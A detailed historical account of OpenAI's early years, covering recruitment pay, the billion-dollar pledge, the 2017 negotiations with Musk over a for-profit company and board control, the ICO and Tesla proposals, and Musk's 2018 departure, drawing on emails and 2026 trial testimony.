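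OpenAI's founding salary was lower than some rival offers, but not all of them. After the rise, it was higher than DeepMind's offer to Schulman, even without the YC stock, though DeepMind may have bid more later. The American technology giants paid far more. Facebook's offer to Zaremba was more than four times OpenAI's salary, though Facebook never put it in a letter. Sutskever gave up the most, testifying in 2026 that Google had offered him $6 million a year to work for DeepMind, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026).

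So at least some researchers seem to have accepted much lower pay for the sake of the mission. It is hard to say how much of the pay cut the mission explains, because they were also choosing their colleagues, and being a founder of a new lab is attractive in itself. There were also limits to what they would give up. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut, and Goodfellow wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. When Brockman asked whether to hold firm on pay, Musk told him to "go higher" and do whatever it took, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

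Musk had also suggested a cheaper way to compete. In his welcome email to the founding team, he recommended looking for obviously brilliant people who had not yet finished their degrees. He wrote that it was better to hire them before they made a breakthrough, which presumably also meant before Google noticed them.

### The billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them on 22 November 2015 that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He was concerned with how the lab would look to recruits and the public, and the surviving emails contain no budget that required a billion dollars.

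In the announcement, the founders wrote that the funders "have committed $1 billion", although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They listed the funders as Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud division, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC's research arm.

OpenAI received much less than was pledged. In a March post, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, about $135 million, was much closer to the original plan than to the pledge. Some of the early money was borrowed. When OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

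In 2023 Musk said he had given OpenAI about $100 million, according to Mollman's (2023) *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. Under oath in 2026 he lowered the figure to roughly $38 million, made up of quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The sworn figure is the one to use, and it fits OpenAI's "less than $45M". News agencies disagree about when he gave the money. The Associated Press dates it from December 2015 to May 2017, while Agence France-Presse, in Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*, dates it from 2016 to 2020. Both could be right if Musk kept paying the rent after he stopped the donations.

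Musk's share of the total depends on when one counts. He contends that his $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*, which implies a total of about $63 million. It is about 28% of the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit eventually raised. Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), describe Musk complaining that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" and that people named on the website had given nothing. The 70% figure may exclude the loan and non-cash contributions.

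Musk therefore has a fair point that he supported the lab financially at the start while others lent it their names. OpenAI also has a fair point, because Musk had promised to cover any funding shortfall, and on a literal reading he owed about $900 million more. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this at the trial until he became visibly irritated. But the founders do not appear to have set a deadline for the money, and researchers deciding whether to join in December 2015 could not have known how weak the commitment was.

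### What "open" meant

The founders wrote in the announcement that OpenAI would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record emailed Musk to argue that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The sender cited an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, and Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders.

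Sutskever replied within the hour. He explained that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He argued that if this can happen, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

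OpenAI quoted this exchange in its March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. The exchange is good evidence of that, and it is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2023 claim that "Open" had meant open source. But in the body of the post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. Those words are awkward for OpenAI because they show Sutskever treating openness partly as an inducement that the lab could withdraw once it had the people it wanted.

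The founders acknowledged that OpenAI might become less open. Altman wrote in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to open-source. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker saying it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved it. In the launch-day announcement, OpenAI said it would spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely", though the word "safely" is missing from the version now on its website. A careful reader in 2016 could have worked out that the promise to publish was conditional, but the founders did not disclose that one of the conditions was the state of the job market.

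This makes the founding promise weaker than it looked, though not necessarily insincere. Sutskever had a real safety argument for becoming less open later, and OpenAI could share AI's benefits without publishing papers. But sharing those benefits lay far in the future, so nobody could check that promise in 2016. Recruits could see OpenAI publishing its research, but the founders already expected to give that up.

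### The Microsoft deal

OpenAI also needed computers. On 16 September 2016 Altman sent Musk a draft agreement under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. The $60 million was the list price, so the computing probably cost Microsoft much less. If OpenAI used less than $10 million of computing, it would still have to pay the difference. In return for the discount, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's software for training neural networks, promote it to other researchers, and "evangelize" Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its preferred public cloud. Altman would appear with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to announce the partnership.

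Musk replied that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time and to let people know about it, but he wanted no contract, no duty to promote anything, and freedom for either side to end the arrangement. Altman said he had reacted the same way to the promotional section and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He explained that the founders had originally wanted only donated spare capacity, but that there was a contract because "the team wanted more certainty" that the machines would be available.

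Four days later Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, reported new terms. Microsoft would do the deal "for a full $50m". OpenAI would owe only a good-faith effort at its own discretion and would not have to evangelize, and either party could end the deal at any time. Musk agreed, provided that Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing. He wrote that it was worth "way more than $50M" not to appear to be working for Microsoft.

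Teller did not say whether OpenAI still had to pay anything. Since $50 million was the discount in the original draft, he may have meant that the discount stayed the same and Microsoft dropped only the conditions. Either way, within a week Microsoft gave up most of what it had asked for. It wanted AI developers on Azure, and OpenAI had some choice of suppliers. Amazon's cloud division, for example, was one of its launch donors.

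OpenAI kept its independence through an agreement with Microsoft that either side could end at any time. Microsoft could therefore switch off the machines whenever it chose, which the researchers had wanted to avoid. Even at a generous list price, Microsoft's discount was larger than everything Musk says he gave OpenAI. One cloud company could already do more for the lab than its biggest donor. Nine months later, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs.

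## The 2017 negotiations over a for-profit OpenAI

Sutskever made that request on 12 June 2017. Over the next hundred days he, Musk, Altman and Brockman agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, argued about who would own and run it, and gave up.

### Why the founders wanted more compute

The request grew out of OpenAI's work on a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI had started with a simpler version that had one player on each side. The program learned by playing against itself, so it always had an equally strong opponent and needed no records of human games. Its progress therefore depended largely on how many machines OpenAI could give it. In the email, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with very small neural networks.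 The five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger, and OpenAI would have to run fewer of them.

He applied his argument for big, fast experiments to OpenAI's projects, writing that it could not accomplish them "even in theory" without ten times as many GPUs. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint", but did not mention OpenAI's legal form.

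A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever compared OpenAI's 600 GPUs with his estimates for its rivals. He put Google Brain at about 100,000 and Facebook's AI lab at 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind gave each researcher 50 for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. On these figures, Brain had about 167 times as many GPUs as OpenAI, and would still have had 20 times as many if OpenAI had expanded to the 5,000 Sutskever wanted. His estimates may be wrong, but he had worked at Google Brain, and the gap was so wide that even a large error would hardly matter.

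He also described how the big companies were using their compute. Facebook had found a way to spread the training of one image-recognition model over 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of compute to search for a better network design, which normally takes researchers a lot of time. The Google example was probably more worrying for a small lab, because it meant that compute could partly replace talent, OpenAI's main strength.

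The purchase price of the 5,000 GPUs was at most $12 million, and Sutskever expected running them for a year to cost another $5–6 million. Donors could have covered both, but not the spending he forecast for later years. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and gave an upper limit of $10 billion for AGI, without explaining how he had reached that figure. It is more than 800 times the purchase price of the GPUs and over 70 times what the nonprofit ever raised in donations.

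Sutskever also thought AGI could arrive soon. He expected deep-learning hardware to get ten times faster each year for the next four or five years. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the right algorithm might take two to four years more, which put AGI around 2023 to 2025. He was too optimistic, and he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020. But the founders negotiated as if he might be right, which helps explain why they fought so hard over board seats at a company that did not exist yet.

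### Cerebras, China and the first plan

More GPUs would only have narrowed Google's lead. Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and he thought the start-up Cerebras might provide one. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras was designing a single chip as large as the wafer. Sutskever thought the design was far ahead of anything Google had and that, if it worked, exclusive access "would put us far ahead of the competition".

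The founders considered merging with Cerebras to get that access. Sutskever's agenda in one email included negotiating merger terms and doing more due diligence, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras*. Brockman called the idea a "reverse merger", which usually means one company merges into another but its people run the combined company. He did not record how this would work for a charity. OpenAI had no shares to offer Cerebras's investors in exchange for theirs.

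Brockman raised the idea with Musk at a meeting on 13 July. That night he told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". Musk had said the nonprofit was definitely right early on but might not be right any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk was still seeking donations, though, and was about to go to Sun Valley, where rich technology and media executives meet every summer, to ask at least one of them for money.

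The plan for exclusive hardware differed considerably from Brockman's hope in 2015 that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely. In July 2017 Sutskever, its research director, wanted to acquire a better chip and keep it from everyone else. He justified this by the mission, writing that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Someone who believes this has a reason to accept almost any change that brings in enough money.

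Musk brought China into the argument on 21 July by forwarding an article. He worried that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". That is a good reason to improve security or publish less, but not to become a for-profit company, which is no harder to steal from than a nonprofit. Brockman agreed "100%" and set out three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and finally a "government project", with question marks for the date. Only the last stage would have done much about Chinese espionage. He and Sutskever had already planned the second for other reasons.

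### The "triggering event"

On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Sutskever had promised in June to solve this version of the game within a month, but it took twice that long. On the night of the win, Musk wrote to the other three: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

Musk did not explain why a video game win should trigger a change of legal form. The win gave OpenAI something to show, though competition with Google was no worse than the day before. Musk had been asking since February 2016 for a result that would make talented people take notice, and such a result also makes it easier to sell shares. The win was also good evidence for Sutskever's argument, since the program had kept improving as OpenAI gave it more machines. The founders had decided in July that they probably needed a company, and they treated the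 win as the signal to start it.

### What each side wanted

The talks were heated almost from the start. Brockman testified in 2026 that when the others rejected Musk's terms at an August meeting, Musk lost his temper, got up and stormed around the table, according to Piedmont Exedra. The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* quotes Brockman as saying, "I actually thought he was going to hit me." He was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and was describing events from nearly nine years earlier. But notes Zilis made at the time confirm that control was already the main problem.

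Zilis spoke to Brockman and Sutskever on the last weekend of August and emailed Musk a summary on 28 August. She sorted their worries into seven questions and added her guess at what would satisfy them, but said she was not advocating any of it.

| Question | What Brockman and Sutskever said | What Zilis thought would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Control at first | Did Musk need absolute control, or could everyone else together overrule him? | Near-full control for Musk, with an override for extreme cases |
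| Duration of control | Nobody should have absolute control of AGI; power had to spread after two or three years | An "ironclad" agreement to reduce Musk to minority control in two or three years |
| Musk's time (three questions) | More control only in return for more time; they most needed help with hardware | Five to ten hours a week, or less time and less control |
| Equity | Brockman leaned towards an equal split; both thought the employees' pool was too small | Stakes a little above a tenth of Musk's for each of them, and a larger pool |
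| First fundraising | Much more than $100 million, since a data centre alone would cost that | $200 million to $1 billion |

They were willing to give Musk, who already ran Tesla and SpaceX, nearly full control for a couple of years in return for about one working day a week. But they insisted that his control be temporary, and that a written agreement guarantee this whatever happened to the three of them. Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." He added that he'd had enough.

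He evidently changed his mind, because within days they were discussing numbers again. Altman testified that Musk's opening figure was 90% of the equity and that it "then softened, but it always was a majority", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By 4 September, according to a message that OpenAI attributes to Zilis, Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. Local News Matters also describes a proposal by Brockman and Sutskever that gave Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%, which left a little over a quarter for Altman, the staff and outside investors. So two of the other three founders had at some point accepted that Musk would own more than half of the company.

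Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor and thought his share should reflect that. Altman recalled Musk arguing that he deserved more because he was the best-known of the four. Altman also testified that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever, whose years of work he thought Musk was undervaluing. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. A 50–60% stake would be worth that much only if the company were worth $133–160 billion, and OpenAI then had fewer than a hundred staff and no product. If the account is accurate, Musk wanted a majority partly for a purpose unrelated to AI or Google.

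According to OpenAI, Musk wanted control because he had been "burned" before by not having it. The other founders asked what would happen to his control when he died. In testimony reported by Bloomberg Government, Altman recalled Musk answering that he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman called this "a particularly hair-raising moment." Musk may only have been thinking aloud, but the answer was alarming to people who thought AGI might be six to eight years away.

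### The arithmetic of the board

Equity and control were separate questions in these talks. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so the owner of 55% of the shares can choose the whole board. OpenAI's founders were instead discussing a board on which particular groups would have a fixed right to seats. Under the formula Brockman and Zilis discussed on 4 September, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more, and the other founders would also have three. A board of six could tie, and in the same exchange one of them asked whether a tie meant that nothing would happen. If so, Musk could have blocked any decision but not forced one through.

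On 13 September, Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman to ask for "four (not three) seats" on the board. Investors in the first funding round would appoint those four directors, and Musk expected to supply most of the money, so he would choose them. Holders of common stock, meaning the founders and staff, would elect the other three, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The extra seat would give Musk a majority instead of a veto. He acknowledged this, writing that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

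Musk's initial control would change as the board grew to include a seat for each new lead investor and some independent directors. He was roughly aiming for 12 members, but thought 16 more likely if the board really was going to decide "the fate of the world".

| Members of the board | Musk's appointees | His share of the votes | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
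| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

On a board of 16, Musk and the other three founders together would have seven votes, short of a majority. Musk called 25% his "min comfort level" and wrote that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose". Bloomberg Government describes the proposal as four seats on a board of 12 and PBS News as four out of seven. Both are right, since they describe the same board at different stages of its growth.

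The problem is in the last column of the table. Musk also proposed that the board could add a new director only if "all but one" of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, six would have to vote in favour. The other founders had only three votes, so at least three of Musk's four appointees would have to approve the eighth member, who would end his majority. At every later size, any two directors could still block a new one. Expanding the board from seven members to 16 would take nine new directors, and Musk's appointees could have blocked any of them, so he would have lost control only if he chose to let the board grow.

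The rule also protected the others a little. Any two of them could have stopped Musk from adding more allies to the board, and because removing a director required the same consent, Musk's four directors could not have removed them on their own. But if the board had stayed at seven, Musk's directors would still have been a majority, and they could presumably have decided everything that needed only an ordinary vote, including who ran the company.

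Musk would have been under some pressure to let the board grow, because a lab that hoped to spend billions on hardware needed outside investors, and they would want the seats he had described. He may well have meant what he wrote. He also told Sutskever that, in his experience, one vote almost never decides the outcome on a board of sensible people, so the issue would probably be moot. But if he really believed that, a fourth seat was worth very little to him, and he could have gone back to three.

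At the 2026 trial, Musk told the jury that he had intended his majority to dilute quickly as more investors joined. He compared it to his stake in Tesla, which started as a majority and is now about 15%, according to PBS News. This is quite believable for his shares. An owner with 55% falls below half once the company sells other investors new shares worth a little over 9% of the enlarged total, and an ordinary funding round usually involves more than that. But his votes on the board could be diluted only with his consent. Tesla is also an awkward comparison, because Musk's stake took about two decades to fall that far and he still runs the company.

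OpenAI responds that it had no assurance Musk would ever give up the majority. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Both men had a lot at stake in their testimony, but the documents from 2017 fit Altman's version better. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for such a contract in August, and Musk had found the request annoying. In his September email, he predicted that his control would shrink but did not promise it.

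### The company Musk registered

By mid-September the founders thought they were close to a deal. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked them to speak to references who had worked closely with him. One pointed out that his Mars project had also started as philanthropy and become a business, and warned that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies.

According to notes OpenAI has published of a call that month, Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic" but "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary corporation, and the founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation. Musk thought it "absolutely vital" that they keep the moral high ground. Sutskever had considered keeping the nonprofit and setting up an ordinary corporation beside it, but he disliked the idea because the corporation would not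 be bound to the mission. He preferred a new entity that was bound to it. Musk agreed, and said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman mentioned it. Musk would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form".

On 15 September Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The name followed the pattern of SpaceX's official name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation. Registering a company costs little, and no staff or technology moved into this one, but the registration suggests that Musk did not oppose a for-profit OpenAI on principle in 2017.

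OpenAI also overstates its case when it writes that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". OpenAI now describes its nonprofit as controlling the company, but the published notes of the 2017 call contain no such proposal. The nonprofit would have survived in some form, but control of the new company would have rested with its own board. As directors of a public benefit corporation, the board's members would have had to weigh its public purpose against profit, but Musk would have chosen most of them.

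### "Honest Thoughts"

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by Brockman and himself. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment the day before, which apparently included a non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit colleagues away. Then they realised they had "made a mistake". They had several serious concerns about Musk and Altman but had not raised them because they were afraid of losing the two men.

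They addressed Musk first and said how much they wanted to work with him. To do so, they were willing to give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they said they had been careless about what control would mean for the world if the company succeeded. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but his conduct in the negotiation had persuaded them otherwise. For instance, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to decide to keep his control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

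Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once a company was really on its way to AGI it would "be much more important than any individual". Musk's claim was plausible in 2017, when OpenAI was little more than its staff and a walkout would have destroyed it. But a company with a huge data centre and a nearly finished AGI could replace founders who left. Written limits on Musk's power would therefore have been most useful once the threat to resign no longer worked.

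They then argued from Musk's own reason for wanting OpenAI, which was his fear that Demis Hassabis would become a dictator through AGI. They wrote that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become one when "some other structure", which they did not describe, could avoid the danger. They also objected that Musk would probably make any purchase of Cerebras through Tesla, which had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. The chip meant to give OpenAI its advantage over Google would then have belonged to another of Musk's companies.

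Their view of Altman was only slightly better. He had "stood his ground" on long-term control when the two of them were ready to let it go, and they valued him as a counterweight to Musk. But they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trying to minimise, used here to mean what he wanted. They could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. The two people who would be building the technology therefore had doubts about both candidates for chief executive.

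Finally, they criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pushed harder about control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This admission is easier to believe because people rarely write such a thing to the person they are bargaining with. Brockman's private journal also supports it. In August, while comparing the for-profit and nonprofit paths, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", according to Local News Matters. He later explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

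Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either go do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". In a second message, he said this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

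### Why the talks failed

By September, all four founders had accepted a for-profit company in principle, largely because of competition. They constantly compared themselves with Google, and Sutskever had given them a technical reason to think donations would not be enough to keep up. But competition can't explain why the talks broke down, since Google's lead gave everyone a reason to settle. Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms for control even though they thought they had the best chance of success with him. Musk, who thought Google was far ahead, still would not put a time limit on his majority in writing.

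Musk has a different explanation. He testified that the two had "gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted a for-profit in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible", according to Bloomberg Government. He is right that they reversed themselves at the last minute, as they admitted. But in August they had told Zilis that nobody should have absolute control of AGI, and she had passed this on to Musk. In September they returned to that position, which they had been willing to drop for the sake of the deal.

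Greed is also a poor explanation for the timing. Under their own proposal, each of them would have received 11% of the new company. By objecting to Musk's control, they risked ending up in a nonprofit with no equity, which is what happened. They may have hoped to do better later without him, and Brockman's notes from November show that he still wanted a for-profit. But money alone does not explain why they gave up a large and fairly certain reward to avoid giving one man control of AGI. Brockman testified that equity was important but that Musk's desire for control was the problem they could not solve, and the 2017 emails support his account.

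A written limit on Musk's control might have saved the deal, although the founders would still have had doubts about Altman and would still have had to choose a chief executive. To accept one, Musk would have had to trust others with control of OpenAI after two or three years. He had helped start the lab because he did not trust Google or Hassabis with AGI, and by late September he also doubted that Brockman and Sutskever would stay.

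### Back to the nonprofit

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to start something else. Musk replied "Ok". According to OpenAI, Zilis said in early October that Musk also wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board.

Altman was also unhappy. Zilis reported that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He disliked that they kept telling the whole team about the negotiations, because he thought this distracted people from their work. He planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

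At least one funder preferred OpenAI as a nonprofit. Altman told Zilis that "Holden" had been "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more, mentioning a figure of $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This was presumably Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI board member who then led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Nonprofit status could therefore attract funding as well as deter it, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

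The founders disagreed about how much donors would give. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Even the higher estimate was a small fraction of the $10 billion in Sutskever's July email. Musk had also said he would stop funding the lab until Brockman and Sutskever committed to stay.

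## Musk's departure and the capped-profit company, 2017–2019

After the equity talks failed in September 2017, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Musk, its main donor, was withholding his money. He might have resumed funding if Brockman and Sutskever had committed to the nonprofit on his terms. According to OpenAI, he wanted two more board seats and a promise from both men not to quit for some time or recruit colleagues away. They never agreed. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and they worried that Musk could start a competitor while they were bound by their promises. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations in the meantime.

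Zilis told the two men that a for-profit with Musk might be possible again in six to nine months, once Tesla had increased production of its Model 3 car. But within weeks Musk called the failure of the talks a happy accident, because he said the company could never have raised enough money. He now wanted OpenAI to merge into Tesla.

### Brockman's ranking of the options

On 6 November 2017 Brockman made private notes on what to do next. He ended with an ordered list:

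1. a public benefit corporation "w/ appropriate control structure"
2. a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding"
3. he and Sutskever "quitting and doing our own thing"

Tesla is not on the list, although it was the most likely source of a very large budget. Brockman wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

The other two founders, Sutskever and Altman, cared less about the legal form. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman said he mostly wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be motivated and free of distractions, and offered to "figure out the b-corp" if they needed one. He also wanted Musk to stay involved. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", but thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit into a company without Musk.

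OpenAI was not yet short of money when Brockman wrote this. He estimated it would need no more than $150 million in 2018 and noted that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders worried about later years, when they expected to need $10 billion. But even $150 million was more than the nonprofit ever raised in donations, so a shortage was not very far off.

### Donations and digital tokens

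The founders decided to try raising donations first. Musk told them it would be very hard. He had tried to win over Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office", and he predicted that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". But he encouraged them to try, and in mid-January 2018, according to OpenAI, he congratulated them on a successful fundraising round.

Brockman told Musk on 31 January that prospective funders who believed AGI could arrive within ten years had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". A nonprofit could accept only the donations. Brockman also wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and he wrote that it was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

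OpenAI's tax disclosures show that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, about seven times the $275,000 salary it had offered its founding team (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands, Got*). But it could not pay many people that much out of donations, and it had no equity to offer them instead.

An initial coin offering (ICO) looked like a way to raise the whole $10 billion, although that was far more than any token sale had raised. In an ICO, an organisation creates digital tokens and sells them to the public. The buyers usually get no shares or votes, so the founders could have raised the money without repeating their argument about control. The plan involved a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis later described the ICO as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests that the tokens would have entitled buyers to computing that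 OpenAI did not yet have.

According to OpenAI, Musk supported the proposed initial coin offering (ICO) in mid-January and said it solved the long-term funding problem. On 21 January Altman warned him that the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it, including "possible unintended effects in the future", but did not say what these were. Ten days later Musk told the others that he would not support an ICO because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility". Brockman replied that the others' thinking had moved the same way.

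OpenAI therefore dropped the token sale before finding out whether anyone would buy. Musk went from supporting the sale to opposing it in at most a couple of weeks, but his objection was sensible, because a lab trying to hire scientists and advise governments on safety had a lot to lose from a failed or dubious sale.

### The Tesla proposal

OpenAI worried constantly about Google and Facebook poaching its staff, but it had already lost one of its best researchers, Andrej Karpathy, to its co-chair's company, Tesla. In early 2017, OpenAI says, Musk asked the lab to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Sutskever, Brockman, the engineer Scott Gray and Karpathy, a founding member, spent significant time on it, and Musk then recruited Karpathy to work at Tesla full-time. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Musk used the charity for his own businesses.

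On 31 January 2018 Karpathy emailed Musk a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders and wrote, "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google." The only remedies he could think of were "a major expansion of OpenAI" and "a major expansion of Tesla AI", perhaps both at once.

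A count of papers is weak evidence that OpenAI was certain to fail. Karpathy had called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman answered that OpenAI did not encourage staff to write papers. Karpathy made a much better case in a second email to Musk.

Karpathy argued that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach DeepMind's scale on its current funding. DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and with its growing team might by then have been spending $500 million a year. Even the higher figure was only 2.5% of Alphabet's 2016 net income of about $20 billion. Karpathy also thought that publishing made OpenAI's position worse. Google could quickly copy any new algorithm and run it on far more hardware, so OpenAI might be helping its main rival "for free".

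Karpathy then considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. He expected this to bring in a lot of investment, but he thought that building a product from scratch "would steal focus from AI research" and that investors might push the lab in the wrong directions. He preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He thought that with OpenAI's help, Tesla could have full self-driving in two or three years, sell many more cars and trucks, and spend the proceeds on AI. He ruled out Apple and Amazon because their "company DNA" was incompatible with OpenAI's.

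Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to ...", although he thought its chances were small too. According to OpenAI, the lab would have had an immediate budget of $1 billion under this plan, and the budget would have grown exponentially. That was nearly seven times the most Brockman thought the lab could use in 2018.

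Karpathy was right about Google's financial advantage, and he was right to worry about investors and products. But Tesla was a strange choice to fund OpenAI, since it was losing money. The plan depended on self-driving cars that Tesla did not deliver in three years. Karpathy also worked for Musk, who stood to gain control of OpenAI's research.

OpenAI says its team did not want to work at Tesla. In September Sutskever and Brockman had objected that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest possible return, and in November Sutskever had said he did not want to be "locked into" the company. Joining Tesla would also have given Musk the control they had just refused him. DeepMind's founders had accepted a similar bargain with Google four years earlier. OpenAI's founders turned down more money than they could immediately spend, so the need for capital alone does not explain the company they eventually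 built.

### Musk's resignation

On the night of 31 January, Brockman replied to Musk that the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also said Altman was working on a new fundraising structure that did not need a public offering.

These two statements are hard to reconcile, and less than three months earlier Brockman had ranked a for-profit first. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk and his staff about their preference. Musk could at least have guessed from the email that some sort of investment was coming.

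Musk had told them that he would either become much more involved or "drop to near zero and publicly reduce my association". At a farewell meeting with the staff on 20 February 2018, he said they should pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, while he worked on advanced AI at Tesla. Five weeks later he was technically still a director, and Zilis had to remind him to send a one-line resignation.

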